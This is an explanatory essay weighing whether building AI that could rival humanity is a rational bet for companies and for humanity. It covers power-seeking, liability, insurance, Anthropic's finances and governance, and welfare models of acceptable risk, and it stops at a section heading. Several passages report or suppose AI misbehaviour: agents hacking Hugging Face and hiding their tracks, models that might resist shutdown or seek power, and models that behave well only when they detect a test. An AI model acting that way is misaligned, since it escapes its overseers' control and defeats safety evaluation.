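# Is building AI that could rival humanity a rational investment or a cultural failing?

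## The question and the two verdicts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the leading frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The heads of all three have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and their companies continue to build more capable systems. Some observers see this as a reasonable investment by people who expect to gain from it. Others see it as a sign that something is wrong with the culture that produces such companies, or with human beings in general.

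On 30 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern deep learning, also signed, but leaders of Meta did not. The statement contains no probability and no call to stop, so someone could consistently sign it and keep building AI, for instance because they believe careful builders make the outcome safer.

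Bengio, who does not run a frontier developer, later told the Wall Street Journal that building machines much smarter than people, with "preservation goals" of their own, would be "like creating a competitor to humanity that is smarter than us", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. Bengio added that even a 1% chance of such an outcome would be unacceptable. A few months later he told Goldman (2026) that his new research had improved his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". His optimism is about a possible technical remedy, which the companies may or may not adopt.

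In September 2026, after a safety researcher's resignation from Anthropic had drawn wide attention, the AI researcher Nate Soares asked in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* why companies that worry about the dangers of AI do not just stop building it. According to the Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, OpenAI and Anthropic expect to manage the risks, and both want the United States, rather than an authoritarian state, to control the most powerful AI. Many people in the industry also regard superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as inevitable. A column that NDTV carried adds the argument that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. Some critics suspect that the companies' warnings are a way to advertise how powerful their products are. If they are right, the companies do not believe their own warnings, which would largely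 explain why they keep building.

### What makes an AI a rival

A rival AI is a system able to compete with humans for control of resources and decisions, whether or not anyone intended it to. A system that could raise money, rent computers and keep people from switching it off would be a rival, even if it were worse than people at tasks such as chess. A chess program that beats every human player is not a rival, because its skill gives it no control over anything outside the game.

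An AI system could compete with people without hating them. Suppose that training has produced a system that steers toward some result. For almost any result, more computing power, money and time in operation will usually make it easier to reach. People need some of the same resources, and they can also switch the system off or change its goal. So a capable system that selects actions only by their effect on the result will tend to select some that take resources from people or limit their power to interfere. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful.

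*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a small experiment that illustrates this. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiding agents learned to move blocks and lock them in place as barriers, and the seeking agents learned to use ramps to get past them. Both sides learned to control objects because it helped them win, although that control was not their goal.

Stephen Hawking compared humanity's possible position to that of ants in a valley that engineers flood for a hydroelectric project, without any ill will towards the ants. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the comparison in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and add that consciousness doesn't matter either, since developers train AI systems to behave strategically whether or not the systems experience anything. Smith (2026) makes a similar point in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing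 on Earth*, noting that submarines outrun fish without paddling fins. In an interview summarised by InternetUA in *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), the physicist Max Tegmark described how a conflict might begin if robots set out to cover California with data centres. Residents would resist the demolition of their houses, and the machines would treat them as an obstacle.

Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, does not accept that AI would behave this way, and holds that people imagine a machine uprising because they attribute human emotions and drives to machines. This objection applies more to the villainous machines in films than to the argument above, which requires a goal and a shared resource but no emotion.

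The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) raises a harder objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the last supports a forecast of catastrophe, and it does not follow from the others. Money would serve most of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system might likewise have goals that restrain it. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and the model refused on sensible moral grounds.

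The logical point seems correct. The evidence from GPT-4o is weaker, because a good answer in conversation does not guarantee good conduct when a system acts on its own. The Hindustan Times reports that in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks. That was far from an attempt to take power over humanity, so it does not establish Thorstad's third claim either. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. It also does not make a complete case for catastrophe, but it notes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Rival AI is best treated as a serious possibility whose probability is unknown, which is enough to raise the puzzle about its builders.

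### Two verdicts about different subjects

The investment verdict is that building AI that could rival humanity is a rational choice for those who decide to build it. Given their goals, their beliefs and their competitors' actions, no other option has a better expected outcome for them.

The defect verdict is that building AI that could rival humanity reveals a fault in human culture or in the human species. The blunt version is that humans are a dumb species. On this view, people with the same knowledge but better values, institutions or sense of danger would hold back.

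Critics who reach the defect verdict locate the fault in different places. Cook, in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, blames modern Western societies, which in his view value only what is material, measurable and profitable. *Artificial intelligence needs rules before humans lose control*, a newspaper column, blames *Homo sapiens*, which it describes as a species with no history of restraint that exploits a place and moves on. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, points to how people perceive risk: they respond to dangers that stir their emotions, and an abstract probability of extinction stirs very little. In Overcoming Bias' *Overcoming Sincere Prestige Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson makes a broader claim, not about AI, that a civilisation can drift into harmful values because people copy those who seem prestigious and sincere.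 If the fault lies in one culture, other cultures should behave differently, whereas any society with the means would build such AI if the fault lies in the species.

Building AI that could rival humanity can be both a rational investment and a cultural failing, because the first verdict is about a firm and the second is about a whole society or humanity.

A choice is *individually rational* if it is best for the person or firm that makes it, given their aims and beliefs and what others do. When the people in front stand up at a concert, a spectator who wants to see does best to stand too. A set of choices is *collectively irrational* if it leaves everyone in the group worse off, by their own aims, than another outcome open to them. Once the whole audience is standing, nobody sees better than before and everyone is less comfortable.

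An *external cost* is harm from a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. For example, a household that burns damp wood gets the warmth while its neighbours get much of the smoke. Human extinction is unusual because the people who ran the AI company responsible would die too, but they would still bear only a tiny share of the total loss.

A little algebra makes the gap visible. Let *g* be what a firm's decision-makers expect to gain by building, *c* what they would lose in a catastrophe, and *d* the amount by which their own building raises its probability. Building pays for them when

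*g* > *d* × *c*.

The corresponding test for humanity is *G* > *D* × *C*, where *G* and *C* are everyone's gains and losses and *D* is the increase in probability from all the firms together. If five firms each add one percentage point, each has a reason to weigh one point against its own profit, but humanity has to weigh all five against everyone's gains. The firms' projects could therefore all pass the firms' own test and still fail humanity's. A project could also be good for humanity but a poor investment for the company that pays for it.

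The investment verdict claims less than it first appears to, because individual rationality takes the builder's beliefs as given. A founder who has thought carelessly about the danger can still make an individually rational choice. The defect verdict needs more evidence than a bad collective result, since sensible individual choices can produce one, as when everyone at a concert stands up to see better and nobody does. Someone who blames the culture or the species has to show either that people misjudged a danger they could have judged correctly, or that they had a way to coordinate and their values kept them from using it.

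Collective irrationality in the strict sense does not cover every case. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, charges that utilitarians at AI companies, people who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. If some builders do want that, the outcome would not leave them worse off by their own aims. A few people would be imposing it on everyone else, and better coordination among the builders would not fix that.

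### Risk per year

Statements about the danger of AI are hard to compare because they cover different periods. A *hazard rate* puts them on one scale. It is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. For an old boiler, it is the chance that the boiler breaks down this winter, given that it has lasted until now.

Wiggins imagines a new form of nuclear power that would give the world cheap and abundant energy but carry a 10% chance of killing everyone at some point in the next 50 years. He thinks most people would decline it. If the yearly hazard rate *h* is constant, the chance of surviving 50 years is (1 − *h*)⁵⁰. Setting that equal to 0.9 gives *h* of about 0.21% a year, or roughly 1 in 475. At least one Anthropic researcher has put the risk from AI at more than 10% within a decade. A 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, five times the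 rate that Wiggins expects most people to refuse.

Small yearly risks add up. At a steady 0.21% a year, the chance of catastrophe within 500 years is about 65%. Rendall and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that nuclear deterrence, though it has held so far, is statistically almost certain to fail in the long run. That conclusion depends on the yearly risk staying well above zero. If the risk began at 0.21% and halved every ten years, the chance of catastrophe over all future time would be only about 3%. Much of the disagreement between racing (developing as fast as possible) and pacing (holding capabilities to a speed that safety work can match) is about whether extra time would lower the later yearly risk.

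### What each explanation predicts

Explaining a choice means saying what caused it, while justifying it means showing that it was right. A man who says he drove home drunk because he missed the last bus has explained his choice but not justified it. There could also be an excellent case for building AI that played no part in any founder's decision. When a company cites curing diseases or the danger from a rival, the argument may be sound without being the company's motive, so evidence of the motive has to come from its conduct.

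The main explanations lead to different expectations about that conduct. Some of the entries below are only tendencies, because one person can have several motives.

| Explanation | Who builds | What they say in private | When a competitor slows down | What would make them stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private profit | People and firms with large financial stakes | They discuss market share, and treat danger as a legal or reputational cost | They speed up and take its customers | Liability, or poor returns |
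| A gamble that could pay for everyone | People who expect vast benefits for humanity | They give the same odds as in public | They change little, unless they think delay is cheap | Worse odds, or proof that waiting costs little |
| Racing | Firms near the front | They would slow down if others did | They slow down too, if they can verify it | An enforceable agreement that covers their rivals |
| Replacement argument (someone less careful would build it anyway) | People who consider themselves safer than their rivals | They name the rivals they fear | They slow down only if the feared rival has slowed | Assurance that no careless rival can build it |
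| Low estimates of the danger | The least worried of those able to build | They play the danger down, whatever they say in public | They see no safety reason to follow | An accident or experiment that changes their estimate |
| Curiosity and prestige | Researchers, including those with little to gain financially | They talk about the problem and about being first | They press on | Disapproval from peers, or a better problem |
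| Successor view (AI may acceptably replace humanity) | People who would accept that replacement | They show little concern for human survival as such | They press on | Reason to think the successors would be worthless |
| Defect of culture or species | One kind of society, if the fault is cultural; every capable society, if it lies in the species | They rarely ask whether to build at all | They and the public hardly respond | New values, or laws that work without them |

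A firm's response to a competitor's slowdown is especially informative about its motives, which are hard to tell apart while everyone is moving fast. A firm racing for profit gains from a rival's pause, whereas one racing only out of fear has less reason to hurry. A proposal to slow down is much weaker evidence, because a firm racing only out of fear would make one, and so would a profit-seeker that expected the others to refuse. In September 2026 Amodei called on companies and countries to "pace" the frontier together, as Franzen (2026) notes in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. China rejected the idea, according to a Rest of World headline in the show notes to Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

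Actual pauses are ambiguous in a different way. NDTV reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training after the Hugging Face hack. Its managers may have decided that the danger was greater than they had thought, or they may have feared lawsuits and regulators. Their discussions at the time and the conditions they set for resuming would help show which explanation is right.

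## What a company, its investors and its staff stand to gain and lose

A company deciding whether to train a more powerful AI model can compare what it expects to earn with what it might lose. Its earnings have no fixed limit, but it cannot lose more than it owns. If its model does more harm than that, other people bear the rest.

### The company's test and society's test

On financial grounds alone, the earlier test for a firm has to include the cost of building the model, *k*, and the loss in a catastrophe is the company's value, *V*. With *g* again for the expected gain and *d* for the added chance of a catastrophe, building pays when

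*g* > *k* + *d* × *V*.

Society's test has the same form but counts everyone:

*G* > *k* + *d* × *C*,

where *G* is the gain to everyone from the model and *C* is all the harm that a catastrophe would do.

If a company is worth $1 trillion and its model adds one percentage point to the chance of human extinction, the company's expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. If it expects to earn $100 billion from the model after building costs, its gain is ten times that loss. For society, the lives of 330 million Americans, valued at $10 million each, come to $3,300 trillion, and 1% of that is $33 trillion, roughly what the US economy produces in a year. A total gain of $100 billion would outweigh society's expected loss only if the added risk were below about 1 in 33,000.

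The $10 million figure is close to what US government agencies use when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Economists derive such figures from how people trade money against small risks. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that will kill one of them, they have together accepted $10 million for one death. None of them has agreed to certain death for $10 million, and it does not follow that 330 million people would agree to die together for $3,300 trillion. Nobody could pay that sum, which is many times the wealth of all American households. The calculation also leaves out the 96% of humanity who live outside the US and everyone who might have been born later. On the other hand, the gain to everyone could be much larger than the company's profit.

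Even $10 billion may overstate the company's financial incentive to hold back. Much of a frontier developer's market value comes from the profit investors expect from its future models. If giving up those models would halve the value of a $1 trillion company, its managers would be accepting a certain loss of $500 billion to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion.

### Who bears the loss

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but nothing more. Someone who put $10,000 into an AI developer loses the same $10,000 whether its model does $2 trillion of harm or $2,000 trillion. The rule is useful because few people would buy shares in a railway or a drug company if they could lose their homes over one accident. But once an accident is large enough to bankrupt the company, a larger one costs the shareholders nothing extra.

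For smaller accidents, lawsuits can bring the two tests closer together. A company that has to pay for all the harm it does will spend money to prevent it. This fails if the company is *judgment-proof*, meaning it doesn't have enough money to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers whether frontier developers could pay damages of $20 billion, about the most insurance any company can buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, because each has net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars.

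Damages deter a company only if it expects to pay them, so they deter the largest harms least. No AI developer could pay damages of $5 trillion, which is about the market value of Apple, the most valuable company in the S&P 500. Victims would recover only a fraction of their losses. After human extinction, there would be no court and nobody to sue. After a permanent loss of human control, a court might still sit but could not enforce its orders.

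Large investors usually own shares in many companies, which affects their attitude to risk in two ways. A fund with 1% of its money in one AI developer can survive that developer's bankruptcy, so it may want the managers to take big risks. But the same fund probably owns shares in banks, airlines and power companies that an AI disaster would damage, so it would bear some of the harm that doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

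Some of the biggest investors have stakes in competing developers. Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI in late 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. A year later it was among the buyers lined up for a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares, along with Google, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, as International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to Price Above Range* reports. An owner of several competitors gains little when one takes customers from another, and could in theory press all of them to be careful. But these investors also sell chips or computing power to AI developers, and sell more when everyone builds more.

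Investors discount future losses, counting a dollar next year as less than a dollar today, because they could invest today's dollar in the meantime. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $1 trillion loss in 20 years counts as about $149 billion now, so a 1% chance of it counts as about $1.5 billion instead of $10 billion. Distant profits shrink at the same rate, so discounting favours building only if the profits arrive before the harm. Discounting also matters little to anyone who expects the danger soon. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

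Founders and staff own shares too. Anthropic went public in November 2026, which made thousands of its employees millionaires, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Each of the seven founders owned about 240 million shares, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each founder's stake was worth about $23 billion at the first day's closing price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would still leave each of them with more than $4 billion. A long delay to the next model would visibly reduce the wealth of an engineer whose savings are mostly in company shares, while a slightly lower chance of catastrophe would not visibly add to it.

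OpenAI's directors had no legal duty to increase profits when they fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. But Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, put pressure on them, and Altman was reinstated within five days. Two of the three directors who had fired him then resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. The staff may have acted out of loyalty to Altman as well as concern for their shares, so it is unclear how much the equity mattered. But the episode does show that a board's legal freedom to ignore profit gives it little power if investors and staff can both threaten to leave.

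### Whether the builders' own lives close the gap

Founders, investors and engineers would die in an extinction along with everyone else, and so would their children. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that they knowingly trade other people's lives for money, but it changes the company's calculation very little. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the document the company filed with US regulators before selling shares. At $10 million each, their lives would be valued at $53 billion. Adding that to the value of a $1 trillion company raises the expected cost of a 1% risk of extinction from $10 billion to about $10.5 billion, compared with $33 trillion for Americans as a whole.

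Rich people usually pay far more than $10 million to protect their own lives, so years of life may be a fairer measure. Someone with 40 years left loses about five months of expected life from a 1% risk of death. Plenty of people would give up five months for a fortune, a place in history and work they love. At a 10% risk, the same person loses four years, and a founder who already has billions can't buy much with a few billion more. Greed would therefore not explain well why founders kept building if they believed their work added ten percentage points to their chance of dying. It would better explain the choice of a junior employee who thinks the risk is small and whose shares would pay for a house.

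Two things weaken the reply. First, other people would face the same loss of life without receiving the fortune. Second, only the risk that a founder's own company adds matters to the founder's decision. If a founder thinks the total risk is 10% but that stopping would lower it by only 0.1 percentage points, because other companies would carry on, then stopping would add about two weeks to the founder's expected life.

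An outside investor has even less reason to think about extinction when choosing what to buy. Buying a few shares does not change the risk, and no other investment would do better if everyone died. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and its bonds would perform identically in that case. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a share price about how likely investors think extinction is. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, and this could have happened even if every buyer had put the chance of extinction at 10%.

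### Liability and insurance

The law could make companies pay beforehand for catastrophes they could not afford afterwards. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages when a company causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse. Suppose an AI system does $100 million of damage, and a court finds that the same carelessness had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion. The company would owe a further $1 billion. The proposal works only if smaller accidents happen first and courts can estimate the chance of disasters that did not occur.

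An insurer that expects to pay for AI developers' accidents has reason to inspect the developers, charge careless ones more, refuse to cover dangerous projects and fund safety research. Insurance also creates *moral hazard*, since an insured company has less reason to be careful. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, argues that insurers could reduce the risk of catastrophic AI accidents more than moral hazard increases it, but only if governments intervene. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

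Trout's remedy is to make a few large developers insure against catastrophes only, because customers and ordinary lawsuits already give them reasons to prevent small accidents. Ideally they would do so through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, and so would want to know how careful they were. Trout would forbid pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because they leave no outsider watching that company.

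Insurers have been unwilling to take on much of the risk. In October 2025 OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That is less than a fiftieth of the $20 billion that Trout treats as the limit of commercial insurance. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic may be unable to buy some kinds of AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026).

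Trout accepts that no commercial insurer can cover extinction, and hopes that precautions against lesser catastrophes would also make extinction less likely. That is plausible where both kinds of disaster would start from the same failure, such as poor security around a powerful model. But a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could also pass the insurer's inspection, which makes the hope less plausible in that case. Anthropic conceded in a draft of its filing that its models' possible awareness of evaluations is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

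For disasters too large for private insurers, Trout suggests that the government charge developers premiums that match the risk. For extinction, this would be a tax on danger, since nobody would be left to make a claim. Such a tax would be hard to set. At the earlier figure of $10 million for each American life, the correct premium for a 1% risk of extinction is $33 trillion, nearly 19 times Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. A charge that high would amount to a ban. A premium of $1 billion would be correct only if the risk were about 1 in 3.3 million, and nobody can measure the risk from a new AI model that precisely.

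These proposals would fill a gap that regulation has mostly left open. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most efforts to manage the risks of AI were still voluntary in early 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

### Anthropic as an investment

The profit explanation also requires that frontier AI makes money, or that investors reasonably expect it to. Anthropic's filings provide unusually detailed figures for one developer. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, Shetti and Basil report in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144% to 47%, which is still exceptionally fast for a company of that size.

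Profit is less certain. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second. It mainly blamed $5 billion of computing capacity secured through expensive short-term deals, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). The net loss for the first nine months of the year was about $104 billion, but CIOL's *Anthropic Eyes $1.4 Trillion IPO, but Can AI Growth Justify the Cost?* (2026) attributes around $94.3 billion of that to non-cash accounting changes. Most of these arose because the company had raised money through notes that convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

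Anthropic's spending commitments are the larger risk. They total $895.4 billion, mostly for computing, and run until 2045. The average is about $47 billion a year, but about $70 billion falls due within twelve months, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026). That $70 billion is slightly more than the company's annual revenue would be if it stayed at its third-quarter level. Anthropic cannot cancel many of the contracts, but it can afford the near-term bills because it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received about $79 billion more from its share sale.

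Whether Anthropic was a good investment depends on when someone bought. In September 2025 investors valued it at $183 billion. By the end of its first day of trading in November 2026 it was worth about $1.75 trillion, so the earlier investors had multiplied their money several times over before the company had made a full year's profit. New shareholders are betting on much more growth. To be worth $1.75 trillion at 25 times yearly earnings, a generous price for a mature company, Anthropic will need a profit of $70 billion a year, which is more than its present annual rate of revenue. It could get there, and even a moderate chance of a very large profit is enough to justify buying the shares, because shareholders can lose no more than they paid.

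Other people could also lose money. Some of Anthropic's suppliers depend on outside financing to buy chips and build data centres, and Anthropic warned investors that without it the capacity might arrive late, cost more or never arrive. Shetti and Basil report that record borrowing for data centres and chips has made lenders warier, and that companies issuing bonds have had to offer higher premiums to attract investors. Some of the industry's money also passes back and forth between its own companies. Nvidia agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn*, and Anthropic uses Nvidia's chips. A financial crash caused by the borrowing would do far less harm than a catastrophe, but it would also be partly an external cost, because savers and borrowers with no connection to AI would suffer.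 If investors expect the government to rescue the industry, they have even less reason to be careful.

Anthropic warned shareholders in its securities filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist being shut down. The section on risks fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in the filing of SpaceX, which also develops AI, according to Boston 25 News. Such warnings are only weak evidence of what managers believe, since companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from later claims that they misled investors. The warnings are also framed in terms of harm to the company, because a securities filing is about dangers to shareholders. For example, Anthropic warned that models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to accidents, regulation and reputational harm that would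 "adversely affect our business".

The draft gave no figure for safety spending. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic had said separately that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing power in one sample week in July. That seems low for a company that warns of existential risk, although some safety research needs skilled people more than computers.

### Whether the founders and the trust loosen the pressure

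Anthropic's founders designed its ownership so that ordinary shareholders cannot force it to put profit first. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. According to Lichtenberg and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it also has five classes of shares.

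| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

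The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses four of the company's seven directors, and holders of Class F and Class A shares choose the other three, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders can keep their 50.1% of the vote even after giving away most of their shares. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the votes of their single Class F share are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. That share disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days.

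This does protect Anthropic from some commercial pressure. A hostile investor cannot buy control, and shareholders who want faster growth cannot vote out the founders. Anthropic warned buyers that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests. It has given outsiders only limited access to a model that was especially powerful for cyberattacks and defence, and it has chosen not to develop image and video generators. The decision about generators is weaker evidence of sacrifice, because the company said it wanted to use its computing power for research as well as safety, and concentrating on its core models may simply have been good business.

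It is less clear that the trust could stop the founders. It cannot dismiss Amodei directly, though it can elect and remove most of the directors. thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and calls it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's four current members are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat is empty. The trust's governing agreement is not public (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), so outsiders cannot tell exactly how secure its powers are.

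Customers, suppliers and staff can put pressure on Anthropic without having a vote. According to thezvi, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter partly because its models had become less attractive than OpenAI's, and Anthropic claims in its filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI. Lenders and suppliers expect payment whether or not a new model is safe to release. But these payments alone would not prevent a pause. With its cash and the proceeds of the share sale, Anthropic could pay $70 billion a year for about three years even without revenue, though it has other costs and its later commitments may be larger. It could also keep selling its existing models while it stopped training new ones. The greater financial danger is that customers would leave for a competitor that had not paused.

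On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. The two positions are compatible if Amodei meant that the company would hold back a particular model until it passed its tests, not that it would fall behind its competitors indefinitely. Public shareholders cannot force him to keep or break the promise. The trustees could try to enforce it by electing directors willing to order a pause, but they would risk the kind of revolt that defeated OpenAI's board in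 2023.

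## Whether the gamble could be worth it for humanity as a whole

A risk that a company imposes on everyone else for profit could still be worth taking for humanity as a whole. AI that could rival humanity might make people far richer and cure deadly diseases. If those benefits are large enough, building it could be rational even for someone who counts every death. Economists often imagine this decision-maker as a benevolent social planner, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build advanced AI.

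### A single gamble

Suppose humanity can either carry on as it is or take one gamble, which kills everyone with probability *p* and otherwise makes everyone's life better. Let *L* be the welfare a person loses by dying and *B* the extra welfare a person gains if the gamble succeeds. Carrying on gives each person *L*, while gambling gives (1 − *p*) × (*L* + *B*) on average. The gamble is worth taking when

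*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If success would make life twice as good, *B* equals *L* and any risk below 50% is acceptable. If success would make life only a tenth better, the limit is about 9%.

What people pay to avoid danger gives an estimate of *L*. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an American who consumes about $40,000 a year. A year of life at present consumption is therefore worth about 6 units, where one unit is a year's consumption. This estimate uses the same $10 million per life as the earlier calculations, but it suits large gambles better because a dollar matters less to people who are already rich.

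The size of *B* depends on how fast extra money loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, welfare grows with the logarithm of consumption, and every doubling adds 0.69 units. At a coefficient of 2, a first doubling adds 0.5 units, the next adds 0.25 and the one after that 0.125. Even unlimited wealth could then add only one unit to the six that people already have. The formula gives these limits on the acceptable risk:

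| Consumption if the gamble succeeds | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Rises tenfold | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| Becomes unlimited | Anything short of certain death | 14% | 8% |

Jones finds it unappealing that a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 would justify almost any risk for unlimited wealth, and economists often assume a higher coefficient. Under that assumption, wealth alone cannot justify a risk much above one in seven.

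These figures describe the average American. With a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half as much should accept a risk of up to 17% to double their consumption, and someone who consumes twice as much should accept less than 4%. The gamble therefore looks best for poor people, but only if the new wealth reaches them, because people who would get none of it should accept no risk for it.

The formula also treats every catastrophe as death. If humans permanently lost control, they might survive in tolerable conditions, which would make the loss smaller than *L*, or their lives might become worse than death, which would make it larger.

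### Growth and longer lives

In the simpler of the two versions of the choice that Jones studies, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year it runs. Society decides when to switch the AI off and keep the gains. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as the growth rate divided by the risk, here 10, is greater than the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

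With a coefficient of 1, the value of a year reaches 10 only after consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, it reaches 10 after consumption has risen by 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk. If the hazard rate is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is only 5, and society should never switch the AI on. Jones admits that both hazard rates are "completely made up", and nobody can yet measure the risk precisely enough to tell 1% a year from 2%.

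In the fuller version, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and mortality either stays the same or halves. Jones calculates the highest acceptable risk in each case.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
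|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a coefficient of 2, infinite wealth justifies a risk of 7.1% here, half the 14% from the single gamble, because people would have become richer anyway. Longer life makes a much bigger difference. Someone who is already rich gains little from more consumption but a lot from an extra year of life, which also directly offsets the years that extinction might take away. In Jones's formula, halving mortality would justify a risk of about 26% even with no extra growth. So for anyone with ordinary attitudes to money, the case for a large gamble depends almost entirely on medical gains.

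The leaders of two frontier developers have given risk estimates to compare with these limits. Smith (2026) reports in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* that Altman once put the risk of extinction from AI at about 2%, and that Amodei has repeatedly given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". With a coefficient of 2, a 2% risk would pass Jones's test in every column, while a 25% risk would pass only if AI also halved mortality, and then only narrowly. Amodei has predicted that AI could double the human lifespan to about 150 years, so he could consistently believe that the danger is severe and the gamble still worthwhile. The comparison is rough, however, because his 25% includes bad outcomes other than extinction.

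### Bostrom's surgery

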